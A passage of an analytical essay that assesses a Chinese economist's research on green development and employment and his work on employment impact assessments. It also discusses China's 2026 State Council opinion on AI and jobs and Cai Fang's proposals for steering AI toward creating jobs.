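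The estimate was 0.477 in the east, 0.185 in the west and 0.169 in the centre. It was 0.245 in provinces where services dominate and 0.054 in industrial ones. The eastern estimate is high enough to suggest a real difference, though its gap with each of the other regions falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between service-based and industrial provinces could easily be due to chance, so Lai and Wang's finding of a clear link in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the two groups differ.

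Fixed effects can't remove changes that occur in only one province. If a large electronics plant opens in Anhui, the province's income, green score and employment rise together, and the estimated effect of green development then includes jobs that the plant created.

The heavy weight on income comes from the entropy method. Local government revenue alone receives 18.8% of the weight, while energy use per unit of output receives 1.2%. Lai and Wang tested their result with weights based on the coefficient of variation and got a similar estimate, 0.161. But that method also gives more weight to indicators that differ widely between provinces, so the test doesn't settle whether income is driving the result.

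They also tried to isolate the causal effect of greening on employment with two instrumental variables, which should affect employment only through the green score. One was the province's own score a year earlier. This year's employment cannot change last year's score, but a long local boom could raise both. The other was the national average score. It is the same for every province in a given year, so it can't be used in a model with year effects, which already absorb everything the provinces share. Without year effects, any national trend in employment can be mistaken for an effect of greening.

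Lai and Wang argue that greening creates jobs partly by expanding services. They measure this expansion by the total value of services, not by their share of the economy, so again a province that simply grew would appear to confirm the argument. A better test would use a policy that reached some places before others. Researchers have studied China's low-carbon pilot cities this way, comparing changes there with changes elsewhere. Lai and Wang chose provincial data because the carbon targets cover the whole country. This gave them wider coverage but weaker evidence of causation.

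Their advice to retrain workers from high-carbon industries is sensible whatever the true value of α. Total employment in a coal province can hold steady while miners lose their jobs and shops hire other people, so a provincial headcount can't show how many miners need help.

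## From employment policy to digitalization and artificial intelligence

Lai has written little on artificial intelligence (AI) that is easy to trace. His 2018 labor market report and his 2023 essay on youth employment mention AI only in passing and do not measure its effect on jobs. His work is more useful on how a government could estimate a decision's effect on jobs before making it. The Chinese government called for such estimates for AI in October 2026.

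### Machines, platforms and the digital economy

In the 2018 report, Lai, Li and colleagues warn that the "golden bowl", a Chinese image for a secure, well-paid job, is rusting. Emerging technology could displace certain industries, whose workers would lose their monopoly-level pay and perhaps their jobs, while other industries can't fill skilled vacancies. They recommend better training. Their summary refers to new technology in general and does not single out AI.

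Falling pay in protected jobs would weaken graduates' reason to wait for them, though Lai does not say so. In the earlier example, if technology cut pay in the better job from 8 to below about 5.9, the graduate should immediately take the lesser job, which pays 5.

In his signed commentary on youth employment, Lai writes that machines will inevitably replace workers as AI, big data and connected devices spread. He still expects manufacturing to employ many young people for a considerable time, and he wants to balance innovation with stable employment. To make factory work more attractive, he proposes reducing manufacturers' costs so that companies earn more and workers' incomes rise.

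This could backfire, because a more profitable factory can also buy robots, and higher wages make robots a better buy. According to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Cai Fang (2025) in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, China already had 1.76 million industrial robots at work in 2023, about 41% of the world total. The number had grown by 17% a year since 2018.

Whether a factory keeps its workers after automating depends largely on how much more it sells. If machines cut the labor needed for each unit by 30%, output has to rise by about 43% to keep everyone employed. The economists Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo, whose work Guo (2026) summarises in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*, weigh this replacement effect against three others: higher productivity can lead firms to hire, lower prices can raise demand, and AI can create new occupations. They report that most researchers are pessimistic about the short run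 and optimistic about the long run. Lai's essay does not estimate these effects, so his "balance" is hard to act on.

He is more hopeful about what officials call the "three new" economy, meaning new industries, new forms of business and new business models. It produced more than 21 trillion yuan in 2022, over 17% of GDP, and grew faster than the economy as a whole. Lai argues that it creates many jobs young people like, and that some who start businesses on online platforms bring others into work. He gives figures for its output but not for the number of jobs. Guo reports that Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of labor, put employment in delivery, ride-hailing, platform and related services at 85 million in 2025.

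Lai accepts that the law does not yet protect platform workers well enough, and he proposes new legal safeguards and better social insurance. He is less consistent about the young people who choose this work. He sees the popularity of new-economy jobs as a point in their favour, but elsewhere in the essay he treats a taste for short jobs with daily pay, which gig work often offers, as a sign of a poor attitude to labor.

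Lai does not say whether platform work belongs to the better or the worse part of the segmented labor market. Much of it probably belongs to the worse part by his criteria, so a graduate who takes a delivery job could find it hard to leave.

Lai himself extends the earlier idea of skill mismatch to digital technology. He calls for more graduates in technical fields partly because of the growth of the digital economy and the move to "intelligent manufacturing", and he notes that engineers are among the most likely to have work soon after graduating.

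That was reasonable advice in 2023, but AI now does much of the work that firms used to give to junior staff. Yuan (2026), in *创新谈丨AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*, cites a Tsinghua University report that puts AI's replacement rate at 87% for junior programmers and 92% for legal document assistants. These rates depend on how researchers define replacement and do not forecast how many people will lose their jobs. Yuan's broader argument is more persuasive: AI is first affecting office workers who follow standard procedures, and many graduates start in such jobs. If she is right, a technical degree is a less reliable way to avoid mismatch than Lai assumed, since some of the jobs it leads to are also at risk.

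His work on education and inequality suggests that AI training could also widen income gaps, as extra university places have sometimes done, if people who use AI well earn more and better-off families learn to use it first. He has not applied this work to AI himself, but Cai warns of an "AI divide" and argues that workers need equal access to the technology, the knowledge to use it and prices they can afford.

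### Estimating effects on jobs in advance

An employment impact assessment is an estimate of how a policy, project or technology will affect jobs, made to inform decisions about it. It resembles the environmental assessments that many countries require before a company builds a dam or a factory. In their 2026 paper, Lai, Wang Qi and Peng Kan examine how China could improve its employment impact assessments.

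They name the habit of putting GDP first as one of the obstacles. Suppose a county has room for either an automated warehouse, which would add 500 million yuan a year to output and 200 jobs, or a food plant, which would add 300 million yuan and 900 jobs. If superiors promote officials for raising GDP, the officials will choose the warehouse. An assessment showing that this means 700 fewer jobs will do little to change their choice unless employment also counts towards promotion.

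They also find that some regions carry out assessments much more fully than others, and that China lacks supporting rules, trained specialists and mature experience. To give assessors a common standard, they design a composite index with macro and micro indicators. It has 30 measures in nine categories, including employment opportunities, environment and structure. The measures include the urban unemployment rate, the number of people in work and labor force participation, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

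Combining such measures guards against a weakness of the unemployment rate, which can fall because people stop looking for work. In a town of 1,000 adults where 700 have jobs and 50 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 6.7%. If 30 of those 50 give up, it falls to 2.8% although nobody has found work. The participation rate also falls, from 75% to 72%, which shows that people have left the labor force.

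But these three measures track a whole labor market over time, while an assessment has to isolate the effect of one decision. If a new system eliminates 300 jobs in a county with 200,000 workers, the unemployment rate rises by at most 0.15 percentage points. A survey of 2,000 workers would miss this, because its margin of error at 5% unemployment is about one percentage point. The assessor would have to count the threatened jobs at the firms involved, estimate how many new ones will appear, and compare the result with what would happen without the system.

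Lai, Wang and Peng want to start the assessments at the county level and work out the method through pilots. They expect the pilots to involve several government departments. Starting in some counties before others would also let researchers test whether assessments change decisions, provided the early counties are not simply those that already gave jobs the highest priority.

A county-level system would have difficulty dealing with AI. A company in Hangzhou might install software to answer customers' calls and then close a call centre in rural Henan, and the Henan county would lose jobs through a decision it had no chance to assess. The paper's abstract presents the method as a tool for employment policy in general and does not mention AI, so applying it to AI is an inference.

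### The October 2026 opinion on AI and employment

The State Council's General Office issued an opinion in October 2026 on adapting to AI while making development "employment-friendly". Such opinions direct ministries and local governments but are not statutes. According to Guo, this one covers six areas and 18 main tasks. Yuan reports that it calls for assessing AI's effects on jobs early and for having AI first take over dangerous and repetitive work and work that few people want.

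The government had been moving in this direction for two years. In a September 2024 guideline on employment, it told authorities at all levels to respond to the effects of AI. A recruitment executive quoted in China Daily's *AI boom brings major changes in employment market* called the guideline the first central document to link AI with the job market. In January 2026 the labor ministry announced that official documents on the subject would follow, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, also calls for strengthening AI's capacity to create jobs, as Economic Daily notes in *实现AI与人才供给双向奔赴* (2026).

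There is no known evidence that Lai influenced the opinion, though he may have been able to reach the people who drafted it. He belongs to the expert database of the State Council's employment group, and his employer, the Central Party School, publishes the newspaper *Study Times*, which carried an article on AI and jobs in November 2025. But a researcher at a state planning institute wrote that article, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, and neither Guo nor Yuan mentions Lai. Lai's 2026 paper also discusses assessments that some regions were already carrying out, and Cai had called in 2025 for continuous assessment of employment effects.

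His method and the government's aim involve different decision-makers. Officials can require an assessment before they approve an industrial park or pay a subsidy, but a firm that buys AI software for its accounts department needs no such approval. A system built around public decisions would therefore miss that purchase. To cover such cases, the government would have to either make firms report planned job cuts or estimate the effects for whole occupations.

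The opinion also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", which Yuan explains as time for workers displaced by AI to change direction. This encouragement may have little effect. Online commenters cited by ChinaTalk argue that Chinese employers risk little even when they refuse severance pay, because most workers avoid the tedious arbitration process and fear that a record of it would hurt their job prospects.

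The opinion's training measures are the closest to Lai's own proposals. They include planned AI courses for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. The opinion also promotes new occupations. Yuan's examples include AI trainers and technicians for automated warehouses. She mentions older shoe-factory workers with a single skill among the people at risk. A short course will probably not turn many of them into AI trainers, so the policy also needs to provide for people who can't make the change.

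### Cai Fang's case for steering AI

Cai, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the government should intervene earlier, while developers and firms are still deciding what AI will be used for. In his 2025 article, he argues that law and policy should steer the technology itself towards creating jobs.

Firms usually look for ways to save on whatever is expensive, and Chinese labor was becoming scarcer and more expensive. The population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128% between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57% worldwide. Using robots was a sensible response. Cai is concerned that AI could become so capable and cheap that firms keep replacing workers even after labor stops being scarce.

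He also argues that higher productivity does not require job cuts. If ten workers make 100 units, a firm can raise productivity from 10 to 12.5 units per worker by dismissing two of them and still making 100, or by using AI to help all ten make 125. Using AI this way keeps everyone employed, but it makes commercial sense only if the firm can sell the extra 25 units.

Cai accepts that firms seek profit, so he wants the government to change their incentives. He argues that the law should favor workers because they are the weaker party, and that people should have the final say over mass dismissals. He would also expand public services. In data from 118 countries, government spending makes up a larger share of the economy as incomes rise, and household consumption a smaller one. Cai reasons that if the state provides more of what families need, employers will face lower labor costs and have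 less reason to automate. This is the weakest step in his argument, because someone has to pay for the services, and if the money comes from payroll contributions, hiring becomes more expensive.

Lai calls replacement by machines unavoidable and concentrates on preparing workers and creating other jobs, while Cai treats it largely as a choice. Their proposals could complement each other. Officials trying to steer AI would need the kind of information that Lai's assessments are meant to provide. Lai hopes to find new jobs in elderly care, where pay is low. Cai's proposal to share the gains from technology across society could help raise that pay, by letting services with slow productivity growth but strong demand pay more than their own productivity would support.

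In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai also calls for changes to welfare and hukou to deal with disruption he considers inevitable. Lai's 2018 and 2023 remarks do not connect hukou with AI. In June 2026 Cai suggested living wages in place of minimum wages, pensions for all older people whether or not they have paid in, and broader income support inspired by universal basic income, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*. Such income support would reach a laid-off shoe worker even if she never found a job in the new occupations.
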